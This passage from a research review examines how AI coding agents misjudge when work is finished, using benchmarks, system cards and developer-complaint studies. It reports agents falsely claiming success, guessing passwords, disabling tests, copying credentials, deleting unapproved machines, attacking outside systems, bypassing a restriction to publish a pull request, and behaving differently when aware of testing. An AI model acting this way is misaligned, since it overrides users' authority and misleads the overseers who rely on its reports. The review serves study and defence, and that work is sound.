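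They then used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one version of a situation into another to see how the decision changes. The model's observations influenced the decision by the middle layers, but the record's influence dominated in the last layers. This is causal evidence that the decision models processed signs of failure but gave them too little weight.

A coding agent could have the same problem, but this would need a separate test. Researchers could shift an agent's hidden states along the direction that Silva and colleagues' correctness probe found, while leaving the code and transcript unchanged. If the agent then stopped sooner, that would show that the signal helps cause the agent to stop.

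### Why agents stop too soon

Stopping too soon greatly affected scores on some early agent benchmarks. In PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers, agents often ended their runs early. A modified harness that prevented this nearly doubled the score of OpenAI's o1 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. At least for o1, the original score partly reflected when the agent stopped, not just its ability.

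The 2026 figures depend heavily on the task and the harness. In *FrogNano*, premature termination caused few of the small coding agent's failures. But when Wang and colleagues ran τ²-bench's telecom tasks without a simulated customer, GPT-4.1 called `done()` and scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. The agent ended each of these runs itself, though a zero doesn't prove that it believed it had succeeded. In a separate trial, where the harness handed control back to the user at any reply without a tool call, about 45% of the runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

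Agents may stop early because they mistake finishing part of a task for finishing all of it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it stopped, claiming only that it had finished "Stage A (Ideation)" and was "Ready for your next instruction." It had proposed a hypothesis and ways to disprove it, but had run no experiments, and it scored zero. Pausing after the first stage would be sensible in a conversation, but no one was going to reply in this run.

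An agent can also lose track of part of the request. Bi and colleagues distinguish "insufficient context", where the model's input lacks essential information, from "context miss", where the model overlooks information in the history. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the login test without breaking old accounts. The context is insufficient if the harness's summary drops the condition about old accounts, whereas it is a context miss if the condition is still there and the agent overlooks it. The fix is incomplete in both cases, but a better summary would help only in the first.

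Anthropic's warning about Claude suggests that limited context can itself encourage agents to stop early. An experiment could give agents identical unfinished work and vary only how much context they believe they have left. If the agents that believe they have less stop sooner, that belief is a cause of early stopping, separate from the difficulty of handling a long transcript.

Training may also have given agents too little reason to keep working, as it apparently did for the image-editing model that received a bonus for declaring correct work done.

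These causes can occur together. To separate them, researchers could intervene just as agents try to stop, repeating the original request to one group and only telling another to continue. If the first group finished more of the missing work, agents in the second group had probably lost track of a requirement.

### Honest mistakes and contradicted claims

An agent that stops too soon and claims success may have made an honest mistake. For example, it may have run the test, seen it pass and had no reason to suspect that another case still failed. That is different from an agent that notes in its reasoning that the test fails, then claims in its final message to have fixed the problem. In some cases between these two, the transcript contains the failure but the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

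Most measurements show only that an agent's claim of success was false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. The agents claimed success in 35.6% of these runs. In 43.5%, they admitted failure, asked how to proceed or handed over to a human. The rest were ambiguous. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. The simulated customer can check the result in telecom tasks, which may discourage false claims, but one domain isn't enough evidence to establish that.

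Advani classified the runs by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully". Human reviewers agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels they checked. But when an agent claims to have issued a refund, the phrase search doesn't show whether the refund failed or went through with another part of the task missing. Some of the false claims may therefore come from agents that finished part of the task and mistook that for finishing all of it.

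In a second dataset, AppWorld, agents record success or failure in a database, so there is no need to interpret their messages. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had marked 75.8% as successful. However, the agents used old models such as GPT-4o, and the figure leaves out runs that ended without a recorded result.

Evidence of honest mistakes is clearest when the agent has little information. In some of the simulated-house tasks from *Done, But Not Sure*, an agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp was on. GPT-5.4 met the physical conditions of these tasks in 92.8% of episodes but ended with a correct report in only 72.0%. It had no feedback beyond what it could see, so misperception is a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues caution that their scores don't identify the internal cause of a wrong report.

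Researchers need the agent's reasoning as well as its final message to find claims that the reasoning contradicts. Advani observes that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench (79%), rationalised completion in its reasoning instead of verifying it. The reasoning was poor, but it agreed with the claim. The *FrogNano* agent often acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway. This is closer to a contradiction, but submitting a patch isn't the same as telling a user that it works.

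The evidence from probes doesn't settle the matter either. A probe may detect a failed step in a model's hidden states even if the failure would never appear in the model's written reasoning. A better test would be to collect false completion claims and count how many follow an explicit statement that the work is unfinished. This would still miss cases where the written reasoning omits something that affected the decision.

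### Tasks that can't be done

Sometimes an agent can't complete the task, and it should stop and say so. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether models recognise such tasks before starting them. They ran three strong models on tasks from four datasets and identified the tools that every successful run had used. They then removed those tools to create 1,036 infeasible tasks (445 from BFCL, 300 from StableToolBench, 184 from API-Bank and 107 from τ-bench). A payment task, for instance, might lose the only tool that can make a payment. Reviewers checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268 were infeasible.

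The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to output STOP if a required tool was missing. The table shows the results for five of the models, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Success on original tasks | Wrongly continued on infeasible tasks | Tokens when it stopped early | Tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
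| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The success column matters because a model that refused every task would never wrongly continue. GPT-5.5 was the best at recognising infeasible tasks but completed fewer of the original tasks than most other models. The hardest dataset was τ-bench, whose tasks involve long exchanges and chains of tools. There the share of wrongly continued tasks ranged from 25.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents not told to check feasibility first would probably do worse.

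Across the nine models, runs that continued until they failed used on average 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. This ratio only approximates what stopping early would save, because the two averages come from different tasks, and the tasks on which a model continued may have needed more tokens to assess.

Another result makes the failures harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues count the infeasible tasks that each model supposedly completed correctly, and suggest that the models had memorised the answers. But these counts exactly match the number of tasks on which each model wrongly continued (for GPT-5.5 on BFCL, both are 106 of 445). Either every such run succeeded, which conflicts with the reported cost of failure, or the runs were counted whether or not they succeeded. In 91 of 100 manually checked cases, the model gave an answer without using any of the required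 tools. In many of the runs counted as continuing, the model may therefore have guessed or recalled an answer rather than searched in vain for a way to do the task.

Agents often discover an obstacle only after they start. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied this situation with ImpasseBench, which adds twelve kinds of faults to 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks. The right response depends on the fault:

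| What goes wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It has no permission to edit the faulty file | Check for permitted ways round the problem, then report that it needs help |
| It can edit the code but can't run the tests | Finish the fix and report that it is untested |
| The sandbox fails twice and then recovers | Retry and carry on |
| The bug is already gone | Confirm this and report that there is nothing to fix |

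When a fault needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. For example, an agent that couldn't edit a file had enough evidence once it had also seen that another user owned the file or that it couldn't change the permissions. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests, and every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence.

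The evidence in the transcript doesn't prove that the agents had drawn the right conclusion from it, but the researchers' next experiment suggests that many could. They added a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it. Agents collected the evidence just as quickly as before, but only 6.7% of runs exhausted the budget. Agents could already end a run and mark the result as unverified in the original harness, so an explicit way to ask for help apparently made stopping without a fix more acceptable. Models differed greatly. The two GPT-5.6 models never exhausted the budget even without the tool, while Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of its runs with the tool.

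The tool also led to a few premature stops. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and left the bug unfixed after the sandbox failed twice. The sandbox would have worked on the next try. On tasks with temporary faults like this one, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

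## Work that continues past the requested endpoint

If an agent stops too soon, the user can usually tell it to carry on, but if it goes too far, it may change or publish something that nobody can take back. Researchers and developers use words such as "overeager" for many kinds of behaviour, only some of which are mistakes about where the work should end.

### Extra work, larger goals and unauthorised means

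Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing login test. The agent could fix the test and then tidy up two neighbouring files. This extra work is a form of overrun. It could instead decide that the project needs a new login system and build one, which makes the test pass as a by-product. That replaces the requested goal with a larger one. Or it could use a colleague's saved password to reach a database that the test needs, and stop as soon as the test passes. In that case it pursues the right goal by unauthorised means.

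Extra work and larger goals are clearly errors about the endpoint. Using unauthorised means needn't be, because it concerns permission.

An agent doing extra work and an agent pursuing a larger goal can make identical changes to the code, but they need different remedies. The first may only need to notice that the test passes. That wouldn't stop an agent that had set out to build a new login system, because most of its plan would still be unfinished. The agent's plan or reasoning may show which happened, but the studies below mostly count the two together, often along with the use of unauthorised means.

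### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real sessions, relies on developers' complaints. It analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most of the sessions were chat histories that developers had exported to public GitHub repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from SWE-Chat, the collection that Lim and Neo used for their continuation audits.

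GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed the episodes in which the developer had corrected the agent or objected to something it did. It had to support each with quotations from the conversation. This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them doubtful. Some contained GPT-5.4's own criticism of the agent rather than the developer's, and others treated a step as never carried out because the log didn't show it. A second pass removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

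GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more kinds of failure. Its labels matched those of human experts in 84% of a sample of 100.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint that the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
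| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

Tang and colleagues call the sixth kind "self-initiated overreach", and it comes closest to a count of endpoint errors. In the two common patterns they describe, the agent either treats a question as permission to change the code or expands a narrow task, for example by adding infrastructure that nobody requested. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. Instead of explaining the format, the agent assumed it was a fault and changed the whole presentation to 4:3, but the developer wanted every slide in 16:9 landscape.

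These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. The 10.20% amounts to about 1,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, only 8% of sessions would contain one.

Many constraint violations have nothing to do with endpoints, such as ignoring a developer's request to reuse an existing to-do list. Others involve unauthorised means, including destructive commands that the developer hadn't approved. But some closely resemble larger goals. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Tang and colleagues classify this as a constraint violation because the developer had stated the limit. The 10.20% therefore leaves out endpoint errors where the developer had said where to stop.

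Inaccurate self-reports are mostly the opposite error. The agent typically claims that something works or is complete, and the developer finds that it isn't. Developers complained about inaccurate self-reports more than twice as often as about overreach, so overreach is probably not the most common way agents get the endpoint wrong, at least among the errors that developers mention.

In 90.50% of all episodes, the developer lost nothing more than effort or trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority. In one, an agent finalised a release without the confirmation it needed. The release hypothesis predicts this kind of behaviour, but a single example doesn't show how common it is or how agents acquired it.

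### Complaints that never reach the log

An unwanted change leads to no complaint in the chat if the developer silently undoes it or never notices it. Minor coding errors are easy to fix without comment, so Tang and colleagues expect their count to miss those more often than it misses overreach. But that expectation applies only to overreach the developer can see. Someone reviewing a code change will notice three extra files, but may not notice that the agent read a stored password.

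How closely people watch their agents could also affect the figures. Overreach made up 11.50% of episodes in code editors but 7.80% in command-line tools, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks. Command-line agents may overreach less, or their users may see less of what the agents do. The command-line complaints also included more constraint violations (49.49% against 32.26%), which would raise the total and lower the share of everything else.

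The same caution applies to changes over time. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Overreach made up a shrinking share of them, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing one. Because the total fell, a growing share doesn't necessarily mean more violations. Developers may also have become more trusting and checked less.

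### OpenAI's simulated deployments

A developer can look for overreach in its own users' sessions without waiting for someone to complain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, describes one way to do this. OpenAI took coding sessions from inside the company, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol generate the final turn. Another model simulated the results of tool calls, using a copy of the codebase and records of the original session. A judge that was shown a simulated session alongside its original and asked to pick the real one chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

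A monitoring model then read each model's reasoning and rated the final turn from 0 to 4. Low ratings cover faults such as overstated confidence. A rating of 3 is for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. A rating of 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI hasn't observed in GPT-5.6 Sol.

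GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company, so the simulation is less likely to have caused the difference. OpenAI stresses that the absolute rate remained low but gives the figure only in a chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at 0.00251, or about one task in 400. At that rate, a developer who assigned 20 tasks a day would encounter such an action about once a month.

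The published examples show that this measure combines different kinds of failure. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on those without asking. It had substituted a different goal but not a larger one. In another, the model needed to keep a data job running and copied saved credentials between machines. The goal was right, but nobody had authorised the method. In the third, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. It had falsely claimed completion after doing too little work, not too much.

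OpenAI suspects that the rise comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, the settings that let it think longest. It also saw stronger effects with system prompts that emphasise persistence. This fits Moonshot's explanation for similar behaviour in Kimi K3. But OpenAI also describes a tendency to treat anything as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it, which could cause overreach even in a model that gives up easily. It doesn't report an experiment that separates these two causes. One could run the same model on the same tasks with and without a persistence prompt, and count how many unauthorised actions came only after an obstacle. Persistence should mainly add unauthorised actions after obstacles, while a permissive reading of instructions should also cause them on tasks without obstacles.

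OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6 on long coding tasks. Transformer objects that inexperienced users probably won't spot an overstep before it does damage, and that people want a capable agent mainly so they don't have to supervise it. Both points seem right, and the second makes a low rate of oversteps only partly reassuring, since people who rely on that rate will watch less closely and notice fewer of the oversteps that do happen.

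The newer model appears to be better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the simulation on 54,218 internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have received fewer flags only because it behaved better when it suspected a test. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

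All four examples of Astra's remaining level 3 behaviour involve unauthorised means. For instance, when a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a running service's secret token to read Slack messages. It was still trying to do what the user wanted. Endpoint errors may therefore be a small part of the behaviour flagged in these simulations, although four examples chosen by the developer can't establish the proportion.

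Tests built around obstacles produce much larger differences. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in simulated security challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute and described in the Astra system card, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. With an explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. Still, the drop from 12% to 0.4% is further evidence that agents overreach less when the limits are explicit.

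### Tests that invite overreach

Benchmarks can measure overreach more often because their designers build in opportunities for it. *SNARE* also searches for the situations in which each agent overreaches most. It combines 24 types of overreach, such as collecting credentials, with five ways of expressing the user's wishes, ranging from explicit permission through silence to explicit refusal. It also adds one or two small pressures to each scenario, in the prompt or the files. Every pairing of an agent product with a model gets 500 runs. The first 360 give each type at least 15 runs, and the software tends to give the other 140 to the combinations that have caused the most overreach so far.

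Agents overreached in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The rates for individual pairings of product and base model ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The product accounted for 56% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, the base model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. The researchers describe the result as an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can provoke overreach, and don't offer it as an estimate for ordinary use.

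OpenHands averaged 36.16%, the worst of the four products, although it had the lowest rates on OverEager-Bench. *SNARE*'s scoring may explain part of this reversal. It counts a run as overeager if the agent takes a forbidden action or adds or removes a file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one model left far more unrequested files in OpenHands than in two other harnesses. If OpenHands encourages agents to leave test scripts behind, *SNARE* would count the scripts as overreach, while OverEager-Bench would mostly ignore them. Separate figures for forbidden actions and stray files would show how much stray files contribute to OpenHands' higher rate.

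*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into the tasks of AuthorizationBench, the source of the 19.2% rate mentioned earlier. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. One judge model checks whether the agent met any of the criteria, and another checks whether it took any of the listed actions. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with all 100 completion verdicts and 97 of the 100 authorisation verdicts.

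Every task includes some pressure to overstep, and these pressures cover all three ways of going too far. One is an instruction with an unclear stopping point, which could lead the agent to do extra work or pursue a larger goal. Another is an urgent item next to the requested work. A third is a forbidden shortcut alongside a slow but permitted procedure, which encourages the agent to use unauthorised means.

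The benchmark's software doesn't signal when a task is complete or end the run at that point, so agents can keep working past the endpoint. This makes the benchmark well suited to studying overrun, but the published rates combine unauthorised actions before and after completion. Overreach also occurs in incomplete runs. Agents took a listed action in 19.1% of completed runs and 19.7% of incomplete ones (106 of 537). In one incomplete run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before completing the task.

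The benchmark's results neither support nor refute OpenAI's suspicion about persistence, which concerns much longer work. Runs ended after 35 turns or about five minutes, which leaves little time for an agent to keep trying to get past an obstacle. Across all models, agents overreached about equally often at low and high reasoning effort (19.3% and 19.1%), so more reasoning doesn't cause overreach in general. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 17.0% of runs at low effort to 13.9% at high effort, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

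### Why the rates can't be compared

The studies differ in what they count and in what they divide it by.

| Source | The percentage is a share of | What counts | Rate | Kinds included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | complaints in real sessions | unrequested action that the developer objected to | 10.20% | mostly extra work and larger goals |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | simulated turns in internal coding tasks | behaviour at severity level 3 | about 0.25% | all kinds, plus false reports |
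| *SNARE* | runs steered towards overreach | a forbidden action or an unrequested file change | 19.51% | extra work and unauthorised means |
| Zhang and colleagues | runs with a built-in pressure | an action on the task's own list | 19.2% | all three |

The last two rates are almost the same by coincidence. The first depends on how the runs were allocated, and the second depends on the mix of pressures. In the simulation on 54,218 tasks, a similar share of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns (19.46%) received a flag at severity 1 or 2, but those flags include overstated confidence, which isn't overreach.

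GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied more than 350-fold across tests. It was 0.135% in that simulation and about 0.25% in OpenAI's earlier one, which used other sessions and fewer categories of misbehaviour. It was between 10.5% and 19.9% on AuthorizationBench, depending on the harness and reasoning effort, and 48% on OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks. The simulations are the best guide to how often agents overreach in ordinary work because they at least start from real tasks, although the monitor misses anything the model's reasoning and actions don't reveal. The benchmarks are better for comparing models or finding out what triggers overreach.

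### The NanoGPT pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that seems to fit the release hypothesis unusually well. OpenAI tested an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each training step.

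OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The competition's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model did that, bypassing a restriction on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other competitors had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which found the idea there.

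OpenAI had asked the model to post its result only on Slack. The model pursued a different endpoint and used unauthorised means to reach it. At least three explanations are possible.

The first is the competing instruction. OpenAI's account shows that the model had two sets of directions for delivering the result and followed the wrong one. This explains why it chose GitHub, but not why it followed the competition's general rules over a specific instruction from the people running the test. The model may have forgotten that instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether forgetting contributed here.

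The second explanation is trained persistence. OpenAI presents the incident as an example of how persistence can lead a model to exploit weaknesses in its environment. The model spent an hour getting past the restriction, whereas earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the pull request. But those earlier models had presumably been trying to submit one too. Persistence would then explain why only this model succeeded, but not why any of them aimed for GitHub. The competition's rules explain that goal, so the two explanations fit together well.

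The third is a learned expectation that projects end in publication, which could have made the GitHub instruction seem like the natural way to finish and the Slack instruction seem like a detail. The case doesn't rule this out, but it can't establish it either, because a model with no such expectation could have read the competition's rules and done the same thing.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a controlled test. They could invent a small competition, so that the model couldn't have learned in training how people usually submit entries, and tell the model to post its results only to an internal channel. One version of the rules would require a pull request, another would require an email to the organisers, and a third wouldn't mention submission. If the model followed whichever rule it found and otherwise used the internal channel, the competing instruction would be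 enough to explain its behaviour. If it opened pull requests even when the rules didn't mention submission, that would suggest a learned expectation of publication. The researchers would still need to find out whether that expectation came from pretraining or later training. Repeating the test with the internal instruction placed just before the final step would show whether forgetting mattered.

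### When users want initiative

But people often want an agent to do more than they asked. Someone who requests a bug fix may also welcome a test that stops the bug from coming back. An agent that asks permission for every small step is also annoying. Some of the developers in the real sessions had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation and complained when the agents kept asking. OpenAI also treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault, and has a test for agents that use them to avoid work they could already do.

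None of these studies asked users how often they welcomed unrequested work. The closest evidence comes from the 13,778 episodes that Tang and colleagues discarded. Of these, 14.97%, or about 2,060, described an unrequested action to which the developer hadn't visibly objected. Developers did object to roughly 1,640 other unrequested actions, so by this count they objected to 44% of those that GPT-5.4 picked out.

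The true share is probably lower still, because the researchers had told GPT-5.4 not to record unrequested actions that drew no objection, and the 2,060 are only the ones it listed anyway. However, developers who didn't object may still have disapproved. When developers visibly resolved a case of overreach, they took over the work themselves 13.33% of the time, compared with 5.52% for all episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse. Many developers may have done so without writing anything.

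Even if users welcome most unrequested work, this doesn't justify every kind. The break-even confidence $c/(b+c)$ applies here too, where $b$ is the time an unrequested action saves a user who wanted it and $c$ is the time it wastes for one who didn't. With invented numbers, an extra test might save ten minutes or take two minutes to delete, so the agent should write it if the user is more than 17% likely to want it. Opening a public pull request might save two minutes or lead to an hour of apologizing and cleaning up, which raises the threshold to 97%. If nobody can undo the action, as with the NanoGPT result, the agent may be unable to reach the threshold by guessing what the user wants.

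Zhang and colleagues would reject this approach, because they argue that an agent acting for someone else should stay within the authority it has been given. Exceeding it undermines the user's control and trust, whether or not the result is harmful. On this view, an agent asked only to suggest emails to delete does something wrong if it deletes them, even if it correctly guesses which ones the user would like to delete. This seems right for decisions that people would want to make themselves, but it is less convincing for small details, where even the limits of the request are hard to identify. In one of their tasks, an agent asked to send some performance dates to a booking agent also included the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human reviewer considered this unauthorised, while the judge model classified it as useful context.

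Asking first would respect the user's authority, and it is associated with less overreach. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. However, the agents chose when to ask, so the difference may partly reflect how cautious they were or which tasks they had. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that contained a question, the agent first asked only after it had overstepped.

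Researchers could better measure what users welcome by tracking whether people keep unrequested changes. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-Chat that found only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the developers' final commits. Researchers could calculate that rate separately for requested and unrequested code. If unrequested code survived about as often, developers would seem to value it nearly as much as what they asked for. This wouldn't work for actions that leave nothing to delete, such as reading a private file or publishing a result.

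## Stating and checking the endpoint from outside the model

An agent has less to guess if the user specifies what counts as finished before work begins. A false claim that the task is done does less harm if something other than the agent checks it before the run ends.

### Settling the endpoint before work begins

The easiest precaution is to have the agent restate the task. An agent asked to fix a failing login test might reply that it will change the login code until the test passes and leave the change uncommitted. A user who wanted a pull request can then say so before the agent starts.

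For larger tasks, the agent can interview the user. OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation, suggests asking Codex to do this and then draft a goal with clear success criteria. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Code Best Practices* gives a similar prompt, in which the user tells Claude Code to skip the obvious questions, dig into the hard parts and write a specification to a file. The user then starts a fresh session to build from that file, which also survives compaction.

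The agent should ask a question only when the expected harm from guessing wrong outweighs the interruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 90% sure of each guess and a question takes a minute of the user's time. A badly named function takes two minutes to fix, so guessing wastes 0.2 minutes on average and the agent should guess. A change that locks out existing accounts might take an hour to fix, so guessing wastes six minutes on average and the agent should ask.

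Agents can also agree on an endpoint among themselves. In an engineering post on applications that take hours to build, Anthropic describes a harness with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator negotiate a "sprint contract" stating what the generator will build and how the evaluator will verify it. The contract for one stage, a level editor for a game maker, had 27 criteria.

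But the agents may agree on something the user didn't ask for. The original request was for a game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner, which was instructed to be ambitious, expanded this to 16 features, including music, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links. The evaluator then checked the generator's work against the longer list. This suited the Anthropic engineer, who found that the generator built too little without a planner. But if a user had wanted only the four original features, the evaluator would still have checked for all 16.

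### A criterion in three parts

An acceptance criterion is a written condition for calling work finished. A full criterion covers the desired result, such as "the login test passes", what must stay unchanged, and what the agent should do if it gets stuck. People often write only the result. In the notation used earlier, the result defines $t^*$, the second part removes actions from $A$, and the third sets when the agent should stop if $t^*=\infty$.

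Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the guide to Claude Code's `/goal` command, recommends specifying a measurable end state, a way to prove it, and any constraints that matter. The list doesn't cover obstacles, though users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns". OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a similar command in Codex. One of its sample goals, for improving a set of prompts, tells Codex to stop when the target is met or when further changes would need product or policy guidance. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) lists a "blocked stop condition" as a separate part of a good goal, for cases where no defensible path remains.

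A full criterion for the failing login test could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What must be true | `npm test -- login` exits with code 0, and its output lists "rejects expired passwords" as passed. |
| What must stay unchanged | No file in `tests/` changes, and every test that passed before still passes. Make no commits and install no packages. |
| What to do when blocked | If the fix needs a change to a test, a new package or access you don't have, stop. Keep your edits, and report the obstacle, the evidence for it and the decision you need. |

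The output has to name the test because a mistyped name could mean that no test runs. The ban on commits makes a passing test the endpoint. The last part gives the agent an acceptable way to finish if the test still fails.

How quickly an agent should give up is harder to specify, because it depends on the obstacle. An agent should retry after a network failure but stop immediately if it lacks a permission. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample goal for converting 47 components of a web application, under which Codex must stop if any test fails. That is safe, but a typo would end the run. Codex's own rule is less strict. According to a copy of its tool description on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, the model may mark a goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred in three consecutive turns. This should prevent some needless requests for help after temporary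 faults, but it also gives an agent that can't edit a protected file two more turns to look for a way round the protection.

Open-ended work may need a definition of what counts instead of a single end state. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes using Codex to look for security bugs in open-source software. The company included a threat model file in almost every goal because the file defines a valid bug without explaining how to find one. The company also recommends giving each agent only one outcome. When a goal asked for both bugs and high test coverage, the run did far better on one than on the other. Neither outcome had a defined endpoint, so the agent could always do more of whichever was going well. Fixed thresholds for both might have helped.

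### Scripts and feature lists

If nothing checks a criterion, the agent may forget or misjudge it, like any other instruction. The strictest check is a script that must succeed before the run may end. In Claude Code, developers can attach one to the Stop hook, which runs each time Claude finishes a turn and can make Claude keep working. For the login test, the script would run the named test, then compare the `tests` folder and the commit history with their state at the start. It wouldn't read the agent's final message, so a false claim of completion couldn't affect the result.

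A script can still pass work that the user wouldn't accept, such as a login page that rejects only the one expired password used in the test. Protecting the `tests` folder doesn't prevent this, but a second test with a different expired password, stored where the agent can't see it, would catch it.

An agent that writes both the code and its check can make the same mistake in both. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes a harness built around such checks and separates write access to the work from write access to the checker. It warns that this separation isn't enough when one model produces both, because their errors may match perfectly. For example, a model that mistakenly uses a 90-day password expiry instead of 60 days could write a faulty login page and a test that approves it.

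Checks also go out of date. *Bounded Loops* describes a check that begins to reject legitimate work because its reference data has aged, which soon draws complaints. A check can also begin to catch fewer errors because the code around it has changed. *Bounded Loops* predicts that this second problem will be more common, and nobody complains about it. The paper proposes running a fixed set of cases through the check after every change to the project, to see whether it still catches as many.

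One script is enough to check a fix for a failing test, but a whole application needs a larger set of checks. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* uses a feature list. One agent sets up the project, and another builds it over many sessions. According to BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, the first agent wrote a file of over 200 features for a copy of the claude.ai website, all marked `"passes": false`. One entry was a button that starts a new chat, tested by opening the main page, clicking the button and verifying that a conversation appears in the sidebar. The coding agent had instructions to edit only the `passes` field in this file.

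ZenML, which includes the harness in a database of case studies, explains that agents lost their memory between sessions and sometimes declared a project complete too early. An agent that opens a half-built application could easily mistake it for a finished one. Since every item on the list starts out marked incomplete, a forgotten feature still shows up as unfinished.

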